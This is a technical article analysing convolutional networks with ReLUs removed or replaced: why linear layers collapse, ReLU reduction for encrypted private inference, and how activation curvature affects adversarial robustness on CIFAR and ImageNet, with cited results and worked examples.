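A convolutional network with no activations and no max pooling is a linear classifier, however many layers it has. Few researchers have removed every activation, so most of the evidence comes from networks that keep some. Much of it comes from work on encrypted data, where ReLUs are slow to compute.

### Why the layers collapse

Without activations, each remaining layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, $f_l(x)=A_lx+b_l$. For a convolution, the matrix holds the kernel's weights, repeated at every position. For average pooling, it holds $1/|W|$ wherever a value belongs to a window. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, has the same form at test time. Putting one layer after another gives

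$$f_2(f_1(x))=A_2(A_1x+b_1)+b_2=(A_2A_1)\,x+(A_2b_1+b_2)$$

which is again a matrix times $x$ plus a constant. The same step absorbs a third layer, then a fourth, until the whole stack is one affine map. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, don't prevent this, because they only add the identity matrix to the block's own matrix.

The small network that tells left bars from right bars shows what can get lost. With average pooling and no ReLU, its margin for "left" simplifies to

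$$\tfrac14\,(S_1-2S_3+S_5)$$

where $S_j$ is the sum of the pixels in column $j$, with the middle three pixels counted twice. Columns 2 and 4 have dropped out. The kernel adds each of them at one position and subtracts it at the next, and the pooling then averages the two. The bright bar is in column 2, so the collapsed network ignores it. In the example image, $S_1$ is 0, $S_3$ is 0.6 and $S_5$ is 1.2, which gives the margin of exactly 0 reported earlier.

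Max pooling prevents the collapse because $\max(u,v)=v+\max(0,u-v)$, which has a ReLU inside it.

### Three points on a line

Suppose the input is a single number $x$. Class A has one example, at 0, and class B has two, at −1 and 1. A network with two ReLUs computes the score

$$\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)-0.5$$

and answers B when the score is positive. The score is −0.5 at 0 and 0.5 at the other two points, so the network classifies all three correctly with a margin of 0.5. If we delete the ReLUs, $x$ and $-x$ cancel and the score is −0.5 everywhere. The network then always answers A. Its accuracy is one third, and no perturbation changes any of its answers.

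Retraining only partly makes up for removing both ReLUs. An affine score's value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1, so if it is positive at both, it is also positive at 0. A network without ReLUs can therefore classify at most two of the three points correctly. If only one ReLU is removed, retraining can restore the original accuracy, because $2\,\text{ReLU}(x)-x$ equals $|x|$, the function the original pair computed.

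| Network | Score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ReLUs | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both deleted, weights unchanged | −0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Both removed, retrained | x − 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| One removed, retrained | 2 ReLU(x) − x − 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The network that always predicts A has the lowest clean accuracy of the four but the highest robust accuracy at a budget of 0.6.

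Max pooling could provide the nonlinearity here in place of the ReLUs. For example, if $x$ has a 0 on each side, a convolution with the kernel (1, −1) produces $-x$ and $x$, and max pooling over these two values gives $|x|$.

### Removing every activation

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Kervolutional Neural Networks*, removed all the activations from LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers, and replaced its max pooling with average pooling. The modified network reached 92.22% accuracy on MNIST, well below the 98% target they used to compare training times. An ordinary convolutional network in another of their MNIST tests had a clean accuracy of 99.17%, so the modified network's error rate was about nine times as high.

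A plain linear classifier does about equally well. The most accurate of the three that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST reached 92.6% accuracy. This agrees with the collapse argument, because without activations or max pooling, LeNet-5 can compute only affine maps, and its small kernels may rule some of those out.

Wang and colleagues changed the activations and the pooling together, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of ReLU alone. Their main interest was kervolution, which replaces the weighted sum in a convolution with a nonlinear function of the kernel and the image patch. LeNet-5 with kervolutions, average pooling and no activations reached 99.11% accuracy. A network therefore needs some nonlinearity to do well on MNIST, but activations are not the only way to provide it.

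Wang and colleagues did not attack the network without activations. It would probably have been easy to fool, as Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifier was.

Removing every ReLU lowers accuracy far more on a harder dataset. In *DeepReDuce*, Jha, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) trained ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-100, which has small colour photographs like CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. A ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 74.46% with all its ReLUs and 18.49% with none. A ResNet-34 with no ReLUs reached 18.16%, so nearly doubling the number of layers did not improve accuracy, as expected if layers without activations collapse into one linear map.

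Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the ResNet-18 without ReLUs has a robust accuracy of at most 18.49% against any attack. Sarkar, Kundu and Beerel (2024), in *Linearizing Models for Efficient yet Robust Private Inference*, measured 26.99% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with all its ReLUs on the same dataset. They used PGD with only seven steps, and a stronger attack would narrow the gap. Still, removing every ReLU looks like a poor defence on CIFAR-100, because it leaves clean accuracy so low.

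### What training does to a linear convolutional network

Two linear networks that can compute the same functions may still learn different ones, because their layers affect training even when they add nothing to what the network can represent. A simple example is a convolution whose kernel $k$ is as long as the input and wraps around at the edges, followed by a fully connected layer with weights $v$. Together they compute a single linear score $\beta^\top x$.

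The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, turns convolution into multiplication. The strength of $\beta$ at each frequency, $|\hat\beta_i|$, is therefore proportional to $|\hat k_i|\,|\hat v_i|$. Suppose training includes weight decay, which penalises the squared weights. For a given $\beta$, the penalty is smallest when the two layers contribute equally at every frequency, and then

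$$\min_{k,v}\big(\|k\|_2^2+\|v\|_2^2\big)\;\propto\;\sum_i|\hat\beta_i|$$

With a single linear layer, the penalty would be $\sum_i|\hat\beta_i|^2$ instead. That penalty is the same for a map that uses one frequency at strength 1 and a map that uses four frequencies, each at strength 0.5. In the convolutional network, the second map has twice the penalty of the first. Weight decay therefore pushes the convolutional network towards maps that use few frequencies.

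Whether this improves robustness depends on what the attacker may change. If the limit applies to the change at each frequency, the attacker can change the score of the one-frequency map only half as much. The usual ℓ∞ limit instead lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The largest change in the score is then $\varepsilon\sum_i|\beta_i|$, summed over pixels, which is large for a wave because it puts weight on nearly every pixel. For a 28×28 image and weights with a Euclidean length of 1, the score can change by about $25\varepsilon$ for a single wave, $28\varepsilon$ for the most vulnerable map, and $\varepsilon$ for a map that uses only one pixel. These numbers don't apply directly to real networks, which have short kernels and many channels, but they show that a linear convolutional network can be robust in one norm and vulnerable in another.

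Extra linear layers may also make training more effective. When Jha and colleagues removed the ReLU between two convolutions, they could merge the two into one after training. After merging, one of their networks had eight convolutional layers and reached 64.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100. A ResNet that had eight from the start reached 62.6% with slightly more ReLUs. The ResNet also had a smaller share of its original channels, so the extra layers may not explain the whole difference.

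### Removing the ReLUs from the last two blocks

The main example of partial removal in research on attacks is Guo and colleagues' VGG-19, from which they deleted the ReLUs in the last two blocks. This made I-FGSM perturbations transfer better to a wide ResNet, but FGSM perturbations transferred less well. Fine-tuning the modified network then improved transfer for both.

Before fine-tuning, perturbations computed on the altered network worked less well against the original VGG-19, whichever attack produced them. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the success rate fell from 66.68% to 45.00% for FGSM and from 99.96% to 90.86% for I-FGSM. Deletion therefore made the iterative perturbations less specific to the original network. One possible reason is that the gradient through a linear block changes less from step to step, so many small steps add up instead of fitting the details of one network.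 Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Guo and colleagues write that removing activations lowers clean accuracy, but they don't give a figure. They also describe the altered blocks as purely linear. The standard VGG-19 ends each block with max pooling, which is nonlinear, so this description is correct only if they changed the pooling too.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked why Guo and colleagues had altered only the last two blocks. In the published version, they explain that skipping more ReLUs makes the network less accurate, and that a poor classifier has gradients unlike those of the models it is used to attack. In a further test that fits this explanation, they froze the earlier layers and fine-tuned only the linear part. Transfer eventually became worse than with the unaltered VGG-19, which they attributed to a lower capacity to learn.

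None of these tests attacked the altered network itself. Ignoring ReLUs only when computing the gradient doesn't always improve the attack. In the three-point network, it makes the two slopes 1 and −1, which cancel, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow.

### How many ReLUs a network needs

Private inference lets a server classify a client's encrypted image without seeing it. Convolutions are fast to compute this way, but ReLUs are slow. Under one protocol, ReLUs took up 93% of the time a ResNet-32 needed to classify an image. Researchers have therefore looked for networks with as few ReLUs as possible. They count each value that passes through a ReLU as one ReLU, so a ResNet-18 has about 557,000 on CIFAR images.

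Jha and colleagues first kept the ReLUs in only one part of the network at a time and retrained it from scratch. A ResNet-18 has an initial convolution followed by four stages.

| Where the ReLUs remain | Number of ReLUs | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 18.49% |
| After the initial convolution | 66,000 | 46.22% |
| Stage 1 | 262,000 | 61.93% |
| Stage 2 | 131,000 | 67.63% |
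| Stage 3 | 66,000 | 67.41% |
| Stage 4 | 33,000 | 58.90% |
| Everywhere | 557,000 | 74.46% |

A single layer of ReLUs near the input more than doubled the accuracy of the linear network. The same number of ReLUs in stage 3 added another 21 points, so their position matters at least as much as their number. Many ReLUs were nearly redundant, since removing the 59% of them in the initial convolution and stage 1 lowered accuracy only to 73.14%. Also removing every other ReLU layer from the remaining stages left 21% of the ReLUs and an accuracy of 72.97%.

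Cho, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Network Linearization for Efficient Private Inference*, let training decide which individual ReLUs to remove. They replaced each one with

$$c\,\text{ReLU}(z)+(1-c)\,z$$

which is a ReLU when $c$ is 1 and leaves $z$ unchanged when $c$ is 0. They started a trained network with every $c$ at 1 and added a penalty on the sum of these values. Once enough of them were close to zero, they rounded each to 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the weights. The early layers again lost most of their ReLUs.

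Bornfeld and Avidan (2025), in *DeepShare*, took a different route. A ReLU multiplies its input by a gate, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and only the gate is expensive under encryption. They let many channels share one gate:

$$x\,\big(\alpha\,\text{gate}(x')+\beta\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the value at the same position in another channel, and training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In a trained ResNet-18, they had found that gates at the same position tend to switch together. By one measure, the number of independent ways the gates varied was only 30–40% of the number of channels. This redundancy may also help explain why Jha and colleagues could remove so many ReLUs with little loss of accuracy.

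The table compares the three methods for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. All the networks were trained with knowledge distillation, in which a reduced network learns to imitate the outputs of the full one.

| ReLUs or gates kept | Whole layers removed (Jha) | Individual ReLUs removed (Cho) | Gates shared (Bornfeld and Avidan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 | 69.50% | 73.75% | 77.98% |
| About 12,500 | 64.97% | 66.53% | 77.29% |
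| 6,000–7,000 | 62.30% | not given | 76.13% |

The smaller networks in the first column also have fewer channels or smaller feature maps, so ReLU removal is not the only reason for their lower accuracy. With 6,000 gates, Bornfeld and Avidan lost only about two points from the full network's 78.23%. However, the last column is not comparable with the others as a measure of nonlinearity, because each gate switches many units and those units are not linear. In the three-point problem, a single gate with $\alpha$ = 2 and $\beta$ = −1 is enough to compute $|x|$.

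### Why robustness may need more capacity

Cho and colleagues also looked at how removing ReLUs limits what a network can fit. They used memorisation capacity, the largest $N$ for which some choice of weights fits any labels between −1 and 1 on any $N$ distinct inputs. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of widths $d_1$ and $d_2$ that keep fractions $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ of their ReLUs, they proved that

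$$N\le\alpha_1(1+\alpha_2)\,d_1d_2+\alpha_2d_2+2$$

The limit is $2d_1d_2+d_2+2$ with every ReLU in place and 2 with none. The proof uses evenly spaced points on a line with alternating labels. The three-point problem is the smallest such case that a linear network cannot fit.

For a fixed number of ReLUs, the upper limit on capacity is highest when the wider layer keeps a smaller fraction of its ReLUs than the narrower layer does. Suppose the layers have 50,000 and 5,000 units and the network can keep 10,000 ReLUs. The best split is about 7,500 in the first layer and 2,500 in the second, or 15% and 50%. This resembles the trained ResNets, whose early layers have the most ReLUs and lost the largest share of them. Cho and colleagues proved that removing ReLUs lowers the upper limit, but the true capacity could lie below the limits before and after removal. Their conclusion that removing ReLUs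 always lowers capacity therefore does not follow.

Fitting the training images is also easier than fitting them robustly. Mądry and colleagues argued that adversarial training needs more capacity because the boundary between classes has to avoid a box of perturbed images around each training image. They found that small networks could learn to classify clean MNIST digits, but predicted the same class for every image when trained adversarially.

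In an example with two pixels, class A has examples at (0, 0) and (3, 3), and class B has one at (2, 1). The line $x_2=x_1-0.5$ separates the classes, so a linear network that uses it can have 100% clean accuracy. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can move (0, 0) across the line to (0.3, −0.3), where the network misclassifies it.

No other straight line withstands a budget of 0.25 or more. If a linear classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the boxes around both A examples, it must also answer A throughout a box of the same size around their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5). That point is only 0.5 away from the B example, so the two boxes meet when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.25. The A examples themselves are at a distance of 2 from the B example, which leaves room for a nonlinear classifier to withstand any budget below 1. Two ReLUs are enough. The network answers A whenever

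$$\text{ReLU}(1-x_1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2-2)>0$$

and B otherwise. If we remove these ReLUs and retrain, clean accuracy can stay at 100% while the largest budget the network can withstand drops from almost 1 to less than 0.25. So when Jha and colleagues removed 79% of the ReLUs and lost only 1.5 points of clean accuracy, they did not show that robustness would survive as well. The example concerns the best possible classifiers, though, and ordinary training may not find the robust one even when the network has enough ReLUs.

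### Robustness with fewer ReLUs

Sarkar and colleagues measured robustness at several ReLU counts. They adversarially trained a full ResNet-18, chose which ReLUs to keep, and fine-tuned the reduced network to imitate the full one. They compared the results with networks made by the method in *Learning to Linearize Deep Neural Networks for Secure and Efficient Private Inference* (Kundu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which doesn't use adversarial training. The figures are for CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack and don't include the spread over repeated runs.

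| ReLUs kept | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, PGD | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 557,000 (all) | 95.88% | 51.18% | 95.23% | 0.01% |
| 150,000 | 95.67% | 47.04% | 95.00% | 0.12% |
| 120,000 | 95.36% | 46.52% | 95.12% | 0.13% |
| 82,000 | 94.43% | 45.75% | 94.24% | 0.28% |
| 50,000 | 93.71% | 44.95% | 93.41% | 0.58% |

The adversarially trained networks look unusually accurate on clean images because they have two modes, each with its own batch normalisation. Sarkar and colleagues measured clean accuracy in the normal mode and robust accuracy in the adversarial mode, so the 95.88% on clean images and the 51.18% under attack come from different modes. In use, the system would have to recognise an attacked image to switch modes, and an attacker could try to prevent that.

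Reducing the network from 557,000 ReLUs to 150,000 lowered robust accuracy by 4.1 points and clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Robustness may depend on ReLUs that clean accuracy does not, as in the two-pixel example, but some or all of the 4.1-point drop could come from a difference in training. The full network was trained on perturbations that raised its loss on the correct labels. The reduced networks were trained on perturbations that moved their outputs away from the full network's outputs on clean images, and they were also trained to match those outputs. The comparison includes no full network trained like the reduced ones, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of removing ReLUs.

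The reduced networks all had the same kind of training, which makes them easier to compare. Going from 150,000 to 50,000 ReLUs lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points and robust accuracy by 2.1. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, going from 100,000 to 50,000 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, going from 300,000 to 150,000 lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and robust accuracy by 3.1. In these comparisons, robust accuracy did not fall noticeably faster than clean accuracy.

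The method also favours clean accuracy. Sarkar and colleagues used only clean images to choose which ReLUs to keep, and they tuned the training to protect clean accuracy. They say this tuning is why robust accuracy fell more than clean accuracy relative to the full network. Robust accuracy might have fallen less if they had chosen the ReLUs using attacked images.

With ordinary training, removing 91% of the ReLUs raised robust accuracy from 0.01% to 0.58%. This gain is too small to count as a defence, especially against an attack with only seven steps. Removing the ReLUs made the networks more linear without making them measurably easier to fool, but the full network had almost no robust accuracy to lose. Testing whether removal helps or harms an ordinarily trained network would require perturbations small enough that the full network still classifies a fair share of the attacked images correctly.

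## What happens when ReLU is replaced by another activation

Replacing ReLU with another activation keeps a nonlinearity between the convolutions, so the network doesn't collapse into a linear map. Most researchers who tried this retrained the network from scratch, usually with adversarial training. Under strong attacks, the change in robust accuracy has ranged from a loss of eight points to a gain of nine, and how well the same activation does can vary widely between experiments.

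### How sharply activations bend

The slope of an activation is the factor by which a unit scales a small change in its input. Its curvature, $\max|\sigma''|$, is the fastest rate at which that slope changes. In the table, $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

| Activation | Formula | Slope | Curvature |
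|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,x)$ | 0 below zero, 1 above | infinite at the kink |
| ReLU6 | $\min(\max(0,x),6)$ | 1 between 0 and 6, otherwise 0 | infinite at both kinks |
| tanh | $(e^x-e^{-x})/(e^x+e^{-x})$ | $1-\tanh^2x$ | 0.77 |
| Softplus | $\ln(1+e^x)$ | $s(x)$ | 0.25 |
| ELU | $x$ above zero, $e^x-1$ below | 1 above zero, $e^x$ below | 1 |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | $\Phi(x)+x\varphi(x)$ | 0.80 |
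| Swish (or SiLU) | $x\,s(x)$ | $s(x)+x\,s(x)(1-s(x))$ | 0.5 |

ReLU has no second derivative at zero, but papers usually treat its curvature there as infinite. When a unit's input rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of Swish rises from 0.45 to 0.55. ReLU6 and tanh flatten for large inputs, which limits how much a perturbation can change a unit's output but can also hide the gradient from an attack, as it did in the saturated networks.

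### Tanh and capped ReLUs on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared several activations in Inception v3, a deep convolutional network for ImageNet. Half of each training batch consisted of adversarial images, made with a single step towards the class that the network considered least likely. Besides tanh and ReLU6, they tried a function they called ReluDecay:

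$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(x)}{1+\beta\,\text{ReLU}(x)^2}$$

It rises at first and then falls back towards zero. With $\beta$ = 0.1, it peaks at 1.58 when the input is 3.16.

The table gives accuracy on clean images and under two iterative attacks. One pushes the prediction towards the least likely class, and the other, I-FGSM, pushes it away from the correct class. The attack budgets are in brightness levels out of 255.

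| Activation | Clean | Least likely class, ε = 2 | Least likely class, ε = 16 | I-FGSM, ε = 2 | I-FGSM, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.5% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 28.4% | 21.0% |
| ReLU6 | 77.7% | 39.8% | 1.9% | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| ReluDecay, β = 0.001 | 78.0% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 32.9% | 24.1% |
| ReluDecay, β = 0.1 | 75.3% | 47.0% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 15.2% |
| tanh | 74.5% | 35.8% | 0.9% | 24.5% | 20.7% |

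Every alternative did better than ReLU against at least one iterative attack, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested using such activations as an additional defence. The gains mostly disappear when we consider both attacks together, because robust accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the accuracies under the two attacks. At a budget of 2, that limit is 28.4% for ReLU, 32.9% for the mildest ReluDecay and 26.7% for the strongest, which had seemed the best defence. At a budget of 16, it is below 3% for every activation.

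The attack also ran for only two or three steps at a budget of 2, where the gains were largest, because the number of steps depended on the budget. Tanh lowered clean accuracy by three points and did worse than ReLU under I-FGSM at every budget, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer it.

ReLU6 is the simplest capped ReLU, and its cap may have had little to do with its small gain. Batch normalisation initially gives each channel a standard deviation of 1, and almost no values at that scale reach 6, so the cap matters only if training makes the values much larger.

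Kurakin and colleagues also trained an Inception v3 on clean images only with ELU in place of ReLU, which made almost no difference. Its clean accuracy was 78.0%, about the same as with ReLU. On 1,000 images at a budget of 16, I-FGSM produced an error rate of 74% with the ELU network and 78% and 79% with the two ReLU networks. The attack towards the least likely class produced an error rate of at least 99% with all three. Of the I-FGSM images that fooled one ReLU network, 46% also fooled the other ReLU network and 45% fooled the ELU network.

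### Smoothing the kink

Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to create the perturbed images and then to update the weights. A ReLU can interfere with both steps. If a unit's input is −0.01, its slope is 0, so the gradient contains no information about that unit, even though raising the input by 0.02 would switch it on. FGSM had the same problem in the small network from the first section.

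*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) expresses the problem as a bound on how much a network's gradient can change between two settings of its weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\|\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_2)\|\le L\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+C$$

For a smooth network, $C$ is zero, so the gradients converge as the two settings approach each other. With ReLU, $C$ must account for the jump in the gradient at the kink, however close the settings are. The paper concludes that adversarial training has a craggier loss landscape with ReLU. The result is an upper bound on the gradient difference, so it doesn't show how often such jumps interfere with training.

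Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their smooth substitute was a steeper version of softplus:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha x}),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With $\alpha$ = 10, the slope at −0.01 is 0.475 instead of ReLU's 0. The first experiments kept ReLU for computing the network's output and used the smooth slope only for computing gradients. To separate the gradient's two uses, they applied the smooth slope to the training attack, the weight update, or both. Training used one-step attacks with a budget of 4/255, and testing used PGD with 200 steps at the same budget.

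| Use of the smooth function in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ReLU) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradient of the training attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradient of the weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both gradients | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks have the same architecture and use ReLU to classify images, but their robust accuracy differs by up to 3.9 points. The difference must come from training, so a kink in the finished network is not enough to explain ReLU's lower robustness here.

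More training compute did not have the same effect. Using two attack steps instead of one raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Training for twice as long raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

The gains were larger when Xie and colleagues also used a smooth function to compute the output. Robust accuracy was 38.7% with the steep softplus, while Swish reached 42.3%, 9.3 points more than ReLU. Clean accuracy with Swish was 69.7%. A ResNet-152 with ReLU, which is three times as deep, reached a robust accuracy of 39.4%.

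Smooth functions such as Swish also give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which might explain their advantage over ReLU. To test this, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and rises gradually for positive ones. It reached 69.4% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy, so most of the gain does not depend on negative inputs.

ELU has a parameter $\alpha$ that multiplies its negative part, and its slope jumps at zero unless $\alpha$ is 1. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. The same change lowered robust accuracy by only half a point with CELU, a version that stays smooth by using $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$ for negative inputs. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the jump, because at $\alpha$ = 2 the slope of ELU just below zero is also twice that of CELU.

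The test attack was reasonably strong. The Swish network's accuracy fell from 48.7% with 5 attack steps to 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200, so more steps would probably lower it only slightly. But Xie and colleagues did not use AutoAttack on ImageNet, and they did not report how much results varied across repeated runs.

Xie and colleagues did use AutoAttack in a shorter test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the results were mixed. Compared with ReLU, Softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, with similar clean accuracy. ELU and Swish, the best activation on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU, so smoothness alone does not make an activation better. Their errors on the training images were also higher, by 4.1 points for Swish and 10.6 for ELU, so overfitting does not explain the worse results. Xie and colleagues suspect that adversarial training on CIFAR-10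 is very sensitive to its settings.

### Low curvature and robust overfitting

Adversarial training often causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on the test images. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and tested them with 20-step PGD and five restarts, both at 8/255. The activations were ReLU, GELU, Swish, Mish (a smooth function similar to Swish) and LiSHT, which is $x\tanh(x)$. The "best" column gives results for the network from the epoch that did best on a separate validation set.

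| Activation | Curvature | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Clean | Robust, best | Clean, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 82.53% | 50.31% | 82.44% |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.46% | 49.25% | 83.73% | 51.06% | 81.62% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 82.81% | 50.15% | 79.25% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 80.05% | 49.62% | 79.96% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 80.55% | 49.41% | 80.57% |

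With Swish, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 7 points, compared with 33 for ReLU. Swish narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy on the training images, without raising it on the test images. If training stops at the best epoch, ReLU has the highest robust accuracy in the table.

Low curvature was more useful on CIFAR-100. At the end of training, Swish had a robust accuracy of 24.29% and a clean accuracy of 52.65%, compared with 18.81% and 51.58% for ReLU. At the best epoch, robust accuracy was almost the same, at 25.82% for Swish and 25.91% for ReLU, so Swish mainly reduces the loss of robust accuracy from training too long.

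Singla and colleagues varied curvature without changing the type of function by training networks with $x\,s(\beta x)$, a Swish with adjustable steepness and curvature $\beta/2$. Overfitting increased as $\beta$ rose from 0.5 to 10, with the gap between training and test images growing from 1.8 to 38.6 points. Robust accuracy on test images still rose from 45.24% to 50.63%, and clean accuracy from 73.57% to 83.57%. With early stopping, the version with $\beta = 10$ beat ReLU by 0.33 points in robust accuracy and 1.24 in clean accuracy.

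This conflicts with the theory that Singla and colleagues offer as an intuition. They consider a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=w_2^\top\sigma(W_1x)$, whose second derivatives with respect to the pixels are

$$\nabla_x^2f(x)=W_1^\top\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

If everything else stays the same, a larger $\sigma''$ makes the score more curved, and by the bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, more curvature brings the nearest adversarial example closer. But training can also change the weights, and $W_1$ appears twice in the formula.

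Singla and colleagues found a similar pattern with leaky ReLU, which has slope $k$ for negative inputs instead of zero. With $k$ = 0.5 the gap was 4.0 points, compared with 33.0 for ordinary ReLU. Both functions have a kink, so a low $\max|\sigma''|$ is not necessary for reducing overfitting. The change in slope over a unit's usual range of inputs would roughly fit both series. That range depends on the weights and the normalisation as well as the activation.

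### Activations with adjustable curvature

Yu and colleagues, who found the highest robust accuracy at curvatures between 4 and 10, used a family of three functions. The first is softplus with a steepness parameter $\alpha$. Taking the derivative and multiplying by $x$ gives Swish, and doing the same again gives the third function:

$$f_0(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha x}),\qquad f_1(x)=x\,f_0'(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},\qquad f_2(x)=x\,f_1'(x)$$

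Their curvatures are $\alpha/4$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$. All three approach ReLU as $\alpha$ grows.

Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each whole number $\alpha$ from 1 to 50, using the adversarial training method DAJAT. At the same $\alpha$, robust accuracy differed clearly among the three functions. Plotted against curvature instead, the results almost coincided up to a curvature of about 15. Beyond 10, robust accuracy declined fastest for the third function.

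The next table compares the tuned functions with standard ones in a ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT. The robust accuracy is from AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Activation | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.01 | infinite | 84.52% | 51.24% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
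| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Tuned softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Tuned Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Tuned third function, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

(The original lists a curvature of 0.362 for Mish, but its second derivative at zero is 0.64.)

The tuned Swish beat ReLU by 3.4 points in robust accuracy and 2.0 in clean accuracy. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once and chose the best curvature after seeing the results, which favours the tuned functions. But all three tuned functions did about equally well, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

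ELU does not fit the pattern. It has a higher curvature than GELU, but its robust accuracy is 8.6 points lower. Curvature may predict robustness within this family but not across activations of different shapes.

The ImageNet results don't fit the best curvature range on CIFAR either. The best smooth activation on ImageNet was Swish, with a curvature of 0.5, and the worst was the steep softplus, with 2.5. SmoothReLU started training with a curvature of 400 and still beat ReLU by 7.3 points. The two experiments used different data, networks and training methods, so the CIFAR range may not apply elsewhere.

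Capping an activation's inputs might also help. In *RCR-AF*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined softplus with a limit on its inputs and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. Under AutoAttack, the best version had a robust accuracy of 51.96%, compared with 49.82% for ReLU, 49.36% for GELU and 47.45% for Swish. It used $\alpha$ = 36, which gives a curvature of 9, and cut off inputs beyond ±1.85. The cut-off was about $66.7/\alpha$, so raising $\alpha$ both increased the curvature and tightened the cap.

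The paper reports the best of three runs for each standard activation, but the capped function had only one run per setting. GELU scored slightly below ReLU in this paper but slightly above it in the 2026 comparison. Differences of half a point between activations are therefore not reliable.

### Whether curvature is the cause

Yu and colleagues attribute their results to a trade-off in the activation's curvature. If it is too low, units behave almost linearly and the network cannot represent complex enough functions, but if it is too high, the loss becomes too sharp. As evidence for the effect of low curvature, they trained networks on clean images only and found that clean accuracy fell as curvature dropped below 4.

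But the steepness parameter doesn't change what a network can express. Write $f_\alpha$ for any function in the family with steepness $\alpha$, and $f_1$ for the same function with $\alpha$ = 1 (so the subscript now stands for steepness). Then

$$f_\alpha(x)=\frac{f_1(\alpha x)}{\alpha}$$

Changing $\alpha$ in Swish only rescales the input and the output, which the weights of neighbouring layers can also do. For example, a unit with incoming weight 1, outgoing weight 1 and $\alpha$ = 14 computes the same function as an ordinary Swish unit with incoming weight 14 and outgoing weight 1/14.

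In a ResNet, batch normalisation sits between the convolution and the activation and cancels any rescaling of the convolution's weights. It then multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, which together can have the same effect as $\alpha$. To turn a ResNet-18 with $\alpha$ = 14 into an equivalent one with ordinary Swish, we can multiply all these scales and shifts by 14 and divide the final layer's weights by 14. Every activation then outputs 14 times its previous value. The skip connections preserve that factor, and the final layer removes it. The two networks give the same scores for every image and are equally robust, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that batch normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero.

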